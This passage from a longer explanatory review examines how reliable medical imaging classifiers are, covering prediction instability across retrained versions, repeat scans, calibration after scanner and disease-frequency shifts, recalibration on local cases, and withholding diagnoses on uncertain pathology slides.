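| D, healthy | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Of the four possible pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, each version ranks three correctly, so both have an AUROC of 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, version 1 flags A and C while version 2 flags B and D, so the two versions disagree on all four patients. In a test set of thousands, rises and falls in individual patients' scores cancel out in much the same way, and a larger test set makes AUROC look steadier.

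The usual confidence interval around an AUROC also doesn't show how reliable the prediction is for any one patient, because it describes average performance across patients. On a smaller test set of 792 X-rays, the 95% interval for pneumonia was 0.137 wide on average, which was enough to cover the spread of 0.054 between versions that came from chance differences in training.

Averaging the scores of ten versions cut the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, from 0.543 to 0.169. Statistical theory predicts nearly the same value, 0.172, because averaging ten independent values divides their standard deviation by the square root of ten. By the same rule, halving the variation again would take 40 versions. Averaging reduces only the random differences between training runs. All 50 versions learned from the same images and labels, so any mistake they all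 learned from those labels remains in the average.

### Conflicting answers among 1,400 models

A score can change a lot without changing the diagnosis. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) counted changes in diagnosis rather than changes in score. They trained 1,400 networks on five kinds of image: abdominal CT, microscope pictures of blood cells, breast ultrasound, cross-sectional scans of the retina, and chest X-rays. For each combination of image type and network design, they trained 50 versions that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer.

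On the blood cells, one design averaged 99.1% accuracy. A group of five versions gave conflicting answers on 1.3% of the images, and all 50 together did so on 3.1%. If the versions' errors had been independent, these figures would have been about 4.5% and 36%, so most of the errors were shared and did not depend on the random start.

Results were much less stable for breast ultrasound, which had only 546 training images and 156 test images. The 50 versions of ResNet50, a common convolutional design, ranged in accuracy from 74.4% to 92.2%, and their answers differed on 48% of the test images.

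Developers usually keep the version of a model that is most accurate on a separate set of validation images, but Lockfisch and colleagues found this an unreliable way to choose. On the retinal scans, accuracy varied between versions by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points on the validation images, but by 3 to 6 points on the test images. The test set had equal numbers of each diagnosis, unlike the training and validation sets, and this exposed differences that had not appeared in validation. More accurate designs tended to produce fewer conflicts, so better training still helps.

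Lockfisch and colleagues then tried a strict form of abstention, in which an ensemble of five versions answers only when all five agree. On breast ultrasound, two single ResNet50 versions gave the same diagnosis for 88.5% of images. Two ensembles of five gave the same diagnosis every time both answered, but an ensemble answered for only 71.3% of images. On blood cell images, ensembles of another design also agreed every time both answered, and an ensemble answered for 99.0% of images.

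Full agreement is unsurprising because the rule nearly guarantees it. Suppose that half of all possible versions classify an image as benign and half as malignant. Two ensembles contradict each other only if all five members of one classify it as benign and all five members of the other as malignant, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 1 in 500. Chance still affects the patient, since one ensemble may answer on a case that another would pass to a doctor. The comparison between ensembles leaves such cases out.

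### When the models agree and are wrong

Five models can agree on an answer and still be wrong, as the breast ultrasound results show. Lockfisch and colleagues built up a group of ResNet50 versions, starting with the least accurate. The first eight conflicted less often than randomly chosen versions did, because they were misclassifying the same images. Conflicts jumped when better versions were added and got some of those images right.

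The weakest versions may have learned little more than which answer is common. About 73% of the images belong to one of the two categories. A program that always chose that category would be right almost as often as the worst version, which was right 74.4% of the time, and several such programs would agree on every patient.

Errors were less likely when the networks agreed. In a separate set of random draws, six ResNet50 versions agreed on 75.3% of the images and were right on 92.4% of those. The best of the 50 single versions matched that accuracy while answering for every image. The unanimous answers still included about 6 errors per 100 images tested, more than a third of the roughly 16 made by a typical single version.

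Adding networks of the same kind would not remove all of these errors. If 90% of versions misread an image, five of them will agree on the wrong answer 59% of the time, and a second ensemble will probably repeat the mistake. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to call a doctor, but its absence gives no information about errors that come from the shared training images.

### Measuring instability patient by patient

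Lockfisch and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in counting conflicts. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 count as a conflict, but 0.10 and 0.49 count as agreement. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) therefore proposes two measures for each patient, both computed from B retrainings of the same model.

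One is the width of the range of predicted risks, after dropping the most extreme 2.5% at each end:

width = (97.5th percentile of the patient's B scores) − (2.5th percentile)

The other is the decision flip rate, which is the share of all pairs of retrainings that put the patient on opposite sides of the threshold. If k of the B retrainings flag the patient, then

flip rate = 2k(B − k) / (B(B − 1))

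For example, if 20 of 100 retrainings flag a patient, the flip rate is 2 × 20 × 80 / (100 × 99) = 0.32. The highest possible rate with 100 retrainings is 0.51, which occurs when they split evenly, so 0.32 is nearly two-thirds of the maximum.

Miller and Blume tested the measures on simulated patients whose true risk they knew. They compared neural networks with logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors. All the methods were about 73% accurate when trained on 500 patients. For patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, a two-layer network had a width of 0.137 when retrained on the same 500 patients and 0.491 when retrained on a fresh sample of 500 each time. Logistic regression had a width of 0.260 with fresh samples and zero with the same 500, because its standard fitting procedure always reaches the same solution from the same data.

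In this experiment, random training caused less than a third as much instability as fresh data, though they describe the two as comparable. A small training set was the bigger problem, as the two-layer network's width fell to 0.154 with fresh samples of 5,000 patients.

The clinical data are tabular records, not images, from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments in which 7% of patients died within 30 days. The networks' predictions varied most for high-risk patients, but usually stayed above the treatment threshold of about 7% whichever version of the network made them. These patients therefore had large widths but small flip rates, so either measure alone would mislead. Both formulas apply to image classifiers without change, although retraining a large image network 100 times takes a lot of computation.

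### Several pictures from one visit

A clinic may photograph the same patient twice, and a model can score the two images very differently. Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout*, give an example from cervical cancer screening. A network scored two photographs of the same precancerous cervix, taken on the same day, at 0.01 and 0.98, either of which would have looked nearly certain on its own.

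They measured such changes on four tasks, using networks with and without dropout. The dropout networks averaged their outputs over 50 passes per image. The table shows results for the networks that sort images into two categories. The disagreement rate is the share of patients whose images did not all fall into the same category. The limits of agreement contain the middle 95% of the differences between scores for the same patient, expressed as a fraction of the possible score range, so narrower limits are better.

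| Task | What the network compared | Disagreement rate, without and with dropout | Limits of agreement, without and with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee arthritis on X-rays | The same X-ray, flipped left to right | 5%, 2% | 0.27, 0.11 |
| Precancer on photographs of the cervix | Two photographs from one session | 23%, 13% | 0.68, 0.33 |
| Breast density on mammograms | Different standard views | 22%, 19% | 0.58, 0.48 |
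| Retinal disease in premature babies | Different views of the retina | 31%, 25% | 0.88, 0.55 |

Only the cervical photographs strictly test repeatability. A different view of the breast or retina contains different information, and Lemay and colleagues had trained the retinal networks on only one of the three views they tested. Flipping a knee X-ray, by contrast, neither adds nor removes information, and the training had included random flips. Even so, a network without dropout that sorted knees into five grades instead of two categories changed its grade for 25% of them after the flip. Dropout lowered this to 10%.

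Across all the classification networks, dropout narrowed the limits of agreement by 16 percentage points and cut the disagreement rate by 7 points on average. Accuracy usually rose slightly, and the average Brier score fell by 0.031. Repeatability stopped improving after about 20 passes. Averaging the passes explained only part of the improvement, because networks trained with dropout were already more repeatable when they made a single pass with it switched off.

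Scores varied most for patients near the border between two categories. Lemay and colleagues attribute this partly to training, which rewards decisive scores. Training pushes the score for a borderline image towards one end of the scale, and a small change in lighting or angle can move it to the other end. Dropout reduced the variation most for these patients.

A system can also become repeatable but useless by giving everyone nearly the same score. The dropout networks' scores covered a similar range to before, so this did not happen to them. But dropout did not help every kind of network. Networks that estimated severity on a continuous scale were usually steadier from the start. For the retinal disease, adding dropout to such a network raised the disagreement rate from 16% to 47% and lowered accuracy from 86% to 79%.

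Lemay and colleagues cite a 2020 test by Kim, Park and Goo, in which a chest X-ray program's scores had limits of agreement of plus or minus 30%. Sharpening or blurring the image changed the scores more than moving the patient did.

### Repeat tests of products and slide readers

Results from finished products tend to be steadier. Dantone, Lacsamana and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical Validation of Multimodal AI Test Predicting Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk*, tested Ataraxis Breast RISK, a laboratory test that estimates the chance that breast cancer will return within five years. The test gives a prognosis rather than a diagnosis, but it uses ordinary tissue slides. An operator processed the same 30 slides on three different days, and every patient stayed in the same risk group, high or low. The intraclass correlation was 0.99, meaning that about 99% of the variation in scores came from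 differences between patients rather than from repeating the test.

Agreement was a little lower when two laboratories used different scanners to process slides from a larger group of 160 patients. About 95% of patients stayed in the same risk group, and those who changed groups all had scores near the threshold.

The test is this stable partly because it averages several networks and combines the slide with facts such as age and tumour size, which don't change when someone rescans the slide. When the researchers introduced errors into about 10% of those facts, agreement fell to 90%. Most of the researchers work for the company behind the test.

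High repeatability was also weak evidence of accuracy here. The test's C-index, the chance that it gives the higher risk to whichever of two patients relapses sooner, was 0.63 in this group, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Only 19 patients relapsed, so the estimate is uncertain, with a range of 0.50 to 0.77. The C-index was 0.71 in an earlier evaluation of 3,502 patients.

Other programs that read slides have also given fairly consistent results. *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* (2023) describes a program that looks for a DNA repair fault in bowel cancer. Its scores for the same slides scanned on two machines had a correlation of 0.98 and differed by 0.01 on average. Simpler models in the same comparison had correlations as low as 0.70. In *Deep Learning Predicts EGFR Mutation Status from Histology Images* (2025), a model predicted from lung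 cancer slides whether a tumour had a mutation that affects the choice of drug. Its yes-or-no answer was the same on five of six scanners for 90.4% of specimens. Changing only the magnification on one scanner altered 7.1% of the answers, so a fair number of results can change even when scores are highly correlated.

*Repeatability of AI-quantified incidental findings on lung cancer screening CT scans* (2026) covers AI-Rad Companion Chest CT, a commercial program that measures the aorta, calcium in the heart's arteries, lung damage and bone density. Its measurements were repeatable enough to assign people to risk categories, even on scans from older machines. The researchers still advise having someone check the measurements and correct errors.

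### Disagreement between pathology foundation models

Retrained copies of one model share many of their errors, so researchers have looked for models that differ more. Pathology foundation models are an obvious choice because different teams have trained them on different slides with different methods. These large models are trained on many slides without diagnostic labels, and smaller classifiers use their image features to make diagnoses. If one foundation model's features don't capture a pattern, every classifier that relies on them may miss it, but a classifier that uses another foundation model may not.

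Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning*, trained five classifiers together, each on the features of a different foundation model. They added two penalties to the usual loss for wrong answers. The first applied when a classifier's scores differed from those of the other four, and the second pushed the classifiers' internal descriptions of each slide closer together. The researchers proved that lowering the first penalty lowers an upper limit on the disagreement between the classifiers.

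Less disagreement doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors, and the results were mixed. On prostate biopsies, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 73.4% when the five classifiers trained separately to 76.6%. On one of two sets of breast lymph-node slides, it fell from 78.9% to 77.2%.

This method measures uncertainty by how evenly the averaged scores are spread over the categories. On the prostate slides, a wrong answer had higher uncertainty than a right one about 82% of the time (a confidence AUROC of about 0.82). This was better than dropout and an ensemble built on a single foundation model. However, the uncertainty tests did not include the five separately trained classifiers, so they don't show whether training the classifiers to agree improved the uncertainty measure or whether using five foundation models was enough. Tchokponhoue and colleagues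 warn that too much alignment may make the measure worse. Classifiers that learn to copy each other can also learn to make the same mistakes, and then they won't disagree when they are wrong.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Foundation Models Disagree*, kept the classifiers separate. Their method, CALIFUSE, takes the answers of five classifiers, each using a different foundation model, and computes a confidence score as the average of two parts. One part depends on how decisive the pooled scores for the whole slide are. The other compares all the classifiers' scores for different sections of the slide and falls as those scores diverge.

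The table compares CALIFUSE with a simple average of the five classifiers on seven tasks.

| Task | ECE, simple average | ECE, CALIFUSE | Confidence AUROC, simple average | Confidence AUROC, CALIFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours, 11 categories | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.746 | 0.882 |
| Kidney cancer type | 0.034 | 0.042 | 0.641 | 0.851 |
| Glioma (a brain tumour), molecular type | 0.129 | 0.072 | 0.706 | 0.823 |
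| Brain tumours, 30 types | 0.190 | 0.076 | 0.587 | 0.778 |
| Triple-negative breast cancer | 0.089 | 0.059 | 0.537 | 0.734 |
| Sarcoma type | 0.335 | 0.175 | 0.525 | 0.665 |
| Bladder cancer growth pattern | 0.166 | 0.084 | 0.483 | 0.584 |

CALIFUSE ranked errors better than the simple average on every task, with little change in accuracy. But the simple average was a weak baseline. According to the paper, it averages the five classifiers' own confidence scores, so if two classifiers each give 0.9 to opposite diagnoses, the result is still 0.9. Averaging their scores for each diagnosis first would give a confidence of 0.5. That method has been hard to beat in other comparisons and would have been a tougher test.

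It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from disagreement between foundation models. When the classifiers split three to two, the first part of the score uses only the two most confident members of the majority, so it can be as high as after a unanimous vote. The dissenters do affect the second part, but it also falls when sections of one slide differ from each other, as they would if a small tumour lay in healthy tissue. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the second part mixes these two effects. The calibration error was generally lower with both parts than with either alone, so both seem to help.

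The formula does not guarantee calibration. With two categories, pooled scores of 0.95 and 0.05 produce a value of only 0.71 for the first part of the formula, and the final average need not match the share of correct answers. Confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 3.5 percentage points for the 11 brain tumour categories, but by 17.5 for sarcoma. Shen and colleagues did not recalibrate the scores, but they suggest adding a step such as temperature scaling when doctors will read the score as a probability. Because the gaps vary so much, each task would need its own correction.

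## Confidence after a change of scanner, hospital or patient mix, studied since 2019

Developers usually check calibration on images from the hospitals that supplied their training data. Another hospital may use a different scanner, see fewer sick patients, or treat diseases that were absent from the training images. Researchers call any such difference between the training cases and the cases a system is used on a distribution shift. How a shift affects confidence scores, and how likely a correction is to work, depend on what has changed.

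### Appearance, frequency and kind of case

Some changes affect only how the images look. Scanners differ in colour, sharpness and file compression, and laboratories cut and stain tissue differently. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024), networks performed worse on the new scanner in 11 of 14 combinations of radiology dataset, task and scanner change. On average, the losses were largest for MRI, moderate for X-rays and minimal for CT. Calibration can worsen even when performance does not, because a new scanner may raise or lower every score without changing their order. With larger changes, more errors go undetected even when a system abstains on uncertain cases, as in the lymph-node test by Jaeger and colleagues.

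A disease can become more or less common while the images of ill and healthy people look the same. The disease scores then rank patients just as well, so diagnostic AUROC doesn't change, but a given score corresponds to a different risk.

The hardest change to handle is a disease that the network never saw in training. A classifier that sorts breast tissue into benign and carcinoma has no category for lymphoma, so when it is given a lymphoma, its softmax scores for those two categories still add up to 1. Adjusting the scores cannot produce the right diagnosis. At best, the network's confidence will be low, but it often isn't, as Bungert and colleagues found with types of skin lesion held out of training.

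### When the disease becomes rarer

Suppose that 10% of patients at a referral hospital have a disease, and that a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated there. Among 1,000 patients, 100 are ill and 900 are healthy. If 9 of the ill patients and 9 of the healthy ones get a score of 0.5, half the people with that score are ill. The score is nine times as common among ill patients (9 in 100) as among healthy ones (1 in 100), so its likelihood ratio is 9.

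Now the hospital lends the system to a screening clinic where 1% of people are ill. Among 10,000 people, 100 are ill and 9,900 are healthy, so 9 ill people and 99 healthy ones get a score of 0.5. Only 9 of these 108 people, or 8.3%, have the disease. In general,

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at the new site / odds of disease at the old site)

Here the calculation is 1 × (1/99) / (1/9) = 1/11, which is a probability of 1/12.

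The correction keeps patients in the same order of disease risk but changes whose diagnosis is most uncertain. A patient with an original score of 0.5 is very probably healthy. An even chance of disease corresponds to an original score of 0.917, because the correction turns odds of 11 to 1 into 1 to 1. A clinic that referred only patients with original scores near 0.5 to a doctor would therefore miss the most uncertain cases.

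Temperature scaling cannot make this correction. A score of 0.5 comes from two equal logits, which stay equal whatever number divides them. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, therefore add a constant for each category:

corrected logits = z / T + b

The software fits T and b to the old calibration cases, but weights each case by its category's frequency at the new site divided by that category's frequency in the calibration set. In the example, ill patients get a weight of 0.01/0.10 = 0.1 and healthy ones a weight of 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. The clinic has to estimate how common the disease is among its patients, but it doesn't need new images with known diagnoses.

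Godau and colleagues tested the method on 30 public tasks, including X-rays, MRI scans, endoscopy and microscope images. They started with equally common categories and made one up to ten times as common as another. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance, even after temperature scaling. The weights and constants kept the error close to zero. The corrected systems also made 25% fewer wrong decisions on average than the uncorrected ones. The benefits held when the researchers used slightly wrong disease frequencies. A follow-up, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), reports that software can estimate the new frequencies reliably from the data.

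These tests changed the frequency of disease by resampling the same images, so ill patients looked the same at every frequency. In practice, a screening clinic is likely to see smaller and earlier tumours than a referral hospital. The likelihood ratios then change too, but the formula corrects only for frequency. Even this simple correction was rare in research. Godau and colleagues found 53 publications since 2020 that used their datasets, and only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

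### Uncertainty estimates on altered images

The first large test of uncertainty methods under distribution shift used everyday photographs, not medical images. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained networks on clean photographs and tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. The table gives the ECE over all 80 combinations of distortion and strength, a quarter of which had an ECE above the upper quartile.

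| Method | 10 categories: median | 10 categories: upper quartile | 1,000 categories: median | 1,000 categories: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Calibration got worse for every method as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean photographs, helped with mild distortions but much less with severe ones. On partly scrambled advertising records, it raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. Ensembles performed best on the photographs, and most of their benefit came from the first five networks. Networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals under moderate or severe distortion, so the ensembles' advantage probably did not come from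 size alone.

None of the methods handled unfamiliar categories well. In one experiment, the classifiers learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, and the test also included sequences from 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of answers given with at least 0.9 confidence were right.

Thagaard, Hauberg and colleagues (2020), in *Can you trust predictive uncertainty under real dataset shifts in digital pathology?*, compared ensembles and dropout on pathology slides and found that uncertainty estimates also deteriorated there. Linmans, van der Laak and Litjens (2020), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology*, tried to detect unfamiliar tissue, on which ordinary networks fail without warning. They used one network with several output branches, which needs only one pass per image, and measured how uncertain the branches were. Researchers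 later tested lung cancer models on slides from other organs.

*Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology* (Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues, 2022) added test-time augmentation to the comparison. *Benchmarking common uncertainty estimation methods with histopathological images under domain shift* (2023) covers incorrect training labels as well as domain shift. In that study, ensembles generally gave better uncertainty estimates and coped better with both problems.

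Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, training 420 models on eight tasks, each with a real change between training and test images. The four medical tasks tested models on mammograms from other scanners, chest X-rays from another hospital, retinal photographs from other countries and lymph-node tissue with different staining. Ensembles were again better calibrated than single models. Models that started from a foundation model were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and ensembles of such models did best.

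For single models, Roschewitz and colleagues found that the most effective correction was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to the tasks, to the calibration set. They added about one for every ten ordinary calibration images. This improved calibration on the changed images for all eight tasks, but often worsened it on familiar ones. A likely explanation is that a network cannot classify a texture correctly, so fitting the correction to textures lowers its confidence in general, which is appropriate only at hospitals where accuracy has fallen. Ensembles already tend to give less extreme scores, which may be why adding textures often made their calibration worse.

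### The same slides on five scanners

In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned each of 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five machines, two of them the same model, so any systematic difference in the results came from the scanning. They compared 13 pathology foundation models and a network trained on everyday photographs. For each, they trained classifiers on a separate public collection to predict tumour grade and three markers that guide treatment (ER, PR and HER2).

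Diagnostic AUROC was mostly similar across the five scanners, although one lower-magnification machine gave consistently worse results for grade. The predicted categories were less stable, with kappa between scanners ranging from about 0.4 to 0.85 depending on the foundation model and the task. High agreement did not always mean good performance, as the photograph-trained network gave fairly consistent HER2 predictions but was poor at telling positive from negative tumours. Only 8.8% of the tumours were HER2-positive, and a classifier that calls nearly every tumour negative will give consistent results on any scanner.

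Thiringer and colleagues plotted each slide's predicted probability on one scanner against its predicted probability on another. For most pairs of scanners, the probabilities were systematically higher on one scanner over at least part of the range. They agreed almost perfectly between the two scanners of the same model. Because the patients were the same, the true share with a high-grade tumour was the same on every scanner, so if the probabilities from two scanners differ on average, they cannot both be well calibrated. The plots do not show which scanner's probabilities are closer to the truth, or how large the ECE is for either scanner.

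Larger and newer foundation models were not consistently more stable. The two models trained on images with captions, CONCH and CONCHv1.5, were the most stable overall but not among the best at the prediction tasks. H0-mini, a small model trained to copy a larger one and to resist such changes, assigned categories more consistently than the larger model, but its probabilities still shifted between scanners. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) reports weaknesses of this kind in all 20 foundation models tested.

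*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) offers a clue to why AUROC can hide these changes. When the same tissue went through different scanners, the features from one foundation model formed clouds of similar shape in different positions, as if each scanner had added a fixed amount to every tile's features. Suppose a simple classifier computes its logit as w·x + b, where x is the list of features and w and b are learned weights. If a new scanner adds d to the features, the logit becomes

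w·(x + d) + b = (w·x + b) + w·d

Every logit changes by the same amount, w·d. If that amount is 1, a score of 0.50 becomes 0.73 and a score of 0.88 becomes 0.95. The patients stay in the same order, so AUROC does not change, but more of them score above the threshold. Adding a constant to the logits would correct this, as it does when disease frequency changes, but dividing them by a temperature would not. This account is approximate because the shift was not exactly the same for every tile and whole-slide classifiers are more complicated.

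### Taking a classifier to another hospital

Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, reports calibration figures for foundation models moved between hospitals. The study trained a simple classifier on the features of each of eight models, using between 1% and 100% of the training labels. One set of tests used lymph-node tiles from five hospitals, all labelled as tumour or normal under the same definition. Training at one hospital and testing at another gave 20 transfers, or 160 combinations with the eight models. Half the tiles at each hospital contained tumour, so differences in disease frequency did not affect the results.

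Koyun also tested four transfers between datasets with different tasks. In one, Koyun trained a classifier to distinguish two kinds of bowel polyp, then tested it on detecting tumour in lymph nodes. No hospital would use a classifier this way, but the test shows what happens to confidence when a system's training doesn't apply to the task.

| | Between hospitals, same task | Between different tasks |
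|---|---|---|
| Combinations of model and transfer | 160 | 32 |
| Combinations in which more training labels raised the ECE on the new images | 10 | 28 |
| Average change in ECE from the fewest labels to the most | −0.149 | +0.082 |
| Share of tests in which a temperature fitted on the original data made ECE worse | 16% | 61% |

In the transfer from polyps to lymph nodes, the classifier using GigaPath, one of the foundation models, had a diagnostic AUROC of 0.487 with all training labels, no better than guessing. Its ECE rose to 0.462, from 0.042 on images like those it had trained on. When half the tiles contain tumour, random guesses with scores close to 0 or 1 have an ECE of about 0.5, so the classifier was almost as overconfident as random guesses can be.

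The training method probably explains much of the contrast. With few labels, a penalty on large weights kept the scores close to even, which made most of the classifiers underconfident on familiar images. More labels allowed more extreme scores, which were closer to the classifier's accuracy at new hospitals where it still worked but made it more overconfident where it did no better than chance. The fitted temperatures were mostly below 1, which raises confidence, so they could also worsen overconfidence where the classifier failed.

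Across both sets of tests, more labels usually worsened calibration when the AUROC on the new images was below about 0.85, and rarely did so above it. This is not a general safety limit, because only one model in the hospital transfers fell below 0.85, CLIP, which was trained on everyday images and captions. Koyun also found that changing the strength of the penalty almost completely reordered the foundation models' ranking by ECE, but left their ranking by AUROC fairly stable. The ECE therefore depends on how the final classifier is trained, so a hospital cannot use an ECE ranking to choose a well-calibrated foundation model.

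The ECE of a badly trained classifier can also be misleadingly low. When trained with 1% of the labels on a set of breast tissue images, the CLIP classifier had the worst AUROC of the eight classifiers but the best ECE after temperature scaling. It put 92% of the test images in one category.

### Correcting the features

Another approach is to make a foundation model's features less sensitive to the scanner before any classifier uses them. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, add a penalty for differences between scanners when training for a specific task. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes retraining a small part of the foundation model on matching tiles from several scanners and stains, without diagnostic labels.

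Further training of this kind can bring the features much closer together. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, it raised a score for finding the same tissue on another scanner from 0.91 to about 0.99 out of 1. The score measures only the features, so a classifier's probabilities could still be wrong.

Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, leave the foundation model unchanged and estimate the scanner correction from the slide itself. Their method, SlideRuler, first learns from slides scanned on several scanners. To correct one region of a new slide, it matches the slide's other regions to similar tissue in a stored collection from a reference scanner and measures how far their features differ. It uses the typical difference to predict the scanner's effect on that region, then subtracts it. The method needs only one scan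 of the new slide and no record of which scanner made it.

Hou and Huang tested SlideRuler with two foundation models on 48 slides, each scanned on five machines. SlideRuler reduced the average distance between features of the same tissue on different scanners by 16.3% to 38.5%. More than 90% of that reduction remained when the comparison regions came from an unrelated slide on the same scanner, so very little of it came from using the slide itself.

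A simpler correction, subtracting each scanner's average shift, reduced the distance by 39% for one foundation model, about the same as SlideRuler. For the other model, both methods reduced it by 21%. SlideRuler did better on scanners left out of its training, for which no average shift was available. Removing the average shift left most of the distance in place, which suggests that a scanner does more than add a fixed amount to every tile.

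The "calibration" in the title of Hou and Huang's paper means aligning features, not matching confidence to accuracy. In simulated data with a known scanner effect, the method cut the share of changed grades from 56.7% to 15.7% in a case designed to be sensitive to the scanner. Hou and Huang did not test diagnoses or probabilities on real scans. An optional safety check, meant to approve only well-supported corrections, approved none for the 48 slides.

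### Recalibrating on local cases

A hospital can collect cases with known diagnoses and use them to recalibrate the system's probabilities. This should work when the system still ranks patients well and only its probabilities are wrong. Recalibration cannot restore a lost ability to tell ill patients from healthy ones. If a classifier does no better than chance, the best recalibration gives every patient roughly the local disease frequency, which is calibrated but does not help with diagnosis.

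A single correction to the confidence scores may not suit every scanner in a hospital. Suppose answers with a confidence of 0.70 are right 60% of the time on one scanner and 80% of the time on another, and each scanner handles half the cases. The pooled accuracy is 70%, so the hospital would measure no gap between confidence and accuracy, even though the confidence is off by 10 points on both scanners. Since Thiringer and colleagues found systematic differences between most scanner pairs, hospitals with several scanner models have good reason to check each one separately.

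The number of cases needed depends on the correction. A temperature is a single number, so it needs few. Koyun normally fitted it on 103 to 32,768 tiles, and using 1% of each set, which left three tiles in one dataset, changed the ECE after scaling by only 0.009. However, those tiles came from the same source as the training images, and a temperature alone cannot correct for a scanner or disease frequency that shifts every logit by a constant. Corrections with many adjustable numbers need far more cases, as Guo and colleagues showed when the most flexible one they tried failed.

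Checking that the correction worked takes more cases than fitting it. If 80% of answers in a confidence group are right, measuring that share to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246 cases

in that group alone, and to within 10 points about 62. Rare diseases are harder still. At a frequency of 1%, a clinic would have to follow 10,000 people to find about 100 who are ill, and its estimate of the frequency would still be uncertain by about a fifth in either direction.

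Local cases can also help train the classifier itself. In *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (2024), adding even a small share of images from the second site to the training data quickly improved grading there. Unlike recalibration, retraining can improve how the system ranks patients, but this result is about grading performance, and the new classifier's calibration would still need to be checked.

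### Changes after installation

Calibration at a single hospital can drift for the same reasons it differs between hospitals. The laboratory may buy a new scanner or change its stain, and the frequency of some diseases varies with the season. How fast calibration drifts in practice is largely unknown. The studies above compare sites, scanners or artificially altered images, and none follows an installed system's calibration over the years.

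Monitoring a model's average score takes little effort, but a rise can have different causes. The disease may have become more common, in which case the model's existing scores are now too low, or a new scanner may make tissue look more abnormal, in which case they are too high. Correcting for disease frequency when the scanner is the cause would raise scores that should be lowered.

Pathology laboratories can tell the two apart because they keep their slides. They can put a few hundred old slides through the new scanner and compare the scores, much as Thiringer and colleagues did. The tissue is the same, so a systematic difference points to the scanner, and finding it requires no new diagnoses. If the old scanner's scores were well calibrated, the laboratory can also use the paired scores to convert new scores to the old scale. Radiology departments cannot easily do this because they would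 have to scan patients again, which for X-rays and CT means more radiation. They have to wait for confirmed diagnoses, which may take years for a cancer missed at screening.

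## Setting aside uncertain slides and scans, from 2022

Setting aside uncertain cases can work without calibrated probabilities, but it requires an uncertainty cut-off above which the system doesn't answer. In several early pathology studies, researchers chose this cut-off after seeing how uncertain the system was about the test slides, which a hospital can't do for future patients. In *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology* (2022), Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues set the cut-off using only training slides, then tested it on slides from other hospitals.

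### From thirty passes to one decision

Their system distinguishes two kinds of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, which need different treatment. They trained it on 941 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, with almost equal numbers of each kind. It handles a new slide in four steps:

1. Software cuts the slide into tiles about 0.3 mm wide, usually more than a thousand of them. Each tile goes through the network 30 times with dropout switched on. The average of the 30 scores is the tile's score, and their standard deviation is its uncertainty.
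2. The software discards every tile whose uncertainty reaches a tile cut-off.
3. It averages the scores of the remaining tiles to get the slide's score, and averages their uncertainties to get the slide's uncertainty.
4. If the slide's uncertainty reaches a second cut-off, the system withholds its diagnosis.

Both cut-offs come from the same calculation, which treats uncertainty as a test for wrong answers. For each possible cut-off, the software computes Youden's index,

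J = (share of wrong answers above the cut-off) + (share of right answers below it) − 1

and it keeps the cut-off with the highest J. The index gives the two shares equal weight, however rare errors are. If a system makes 10 errors in 1,000 answers, catching one more error adds 0.1 to J, so the software will withhold up to 98 more right answers to catch it. Nobody chooses an error rate or a workload in advance, and the answered share can therefore vary a lot from one dataset to the next.

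Discarding uncertain tiles also removes irrelevant tissue. The training tiles came only from areas that pathologists had outlined as tumour, but a new slide also contains normal lung. Two pathologists reviewed one cluster of 36 uncertain tiles and found that all the tiles appeared benign, with only tiny bits of tumour. However, a slide can pass with only a few confident tiles, because the discarded ones don't count towards its uncertainty.

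### Why the test cases must not set the cut-off

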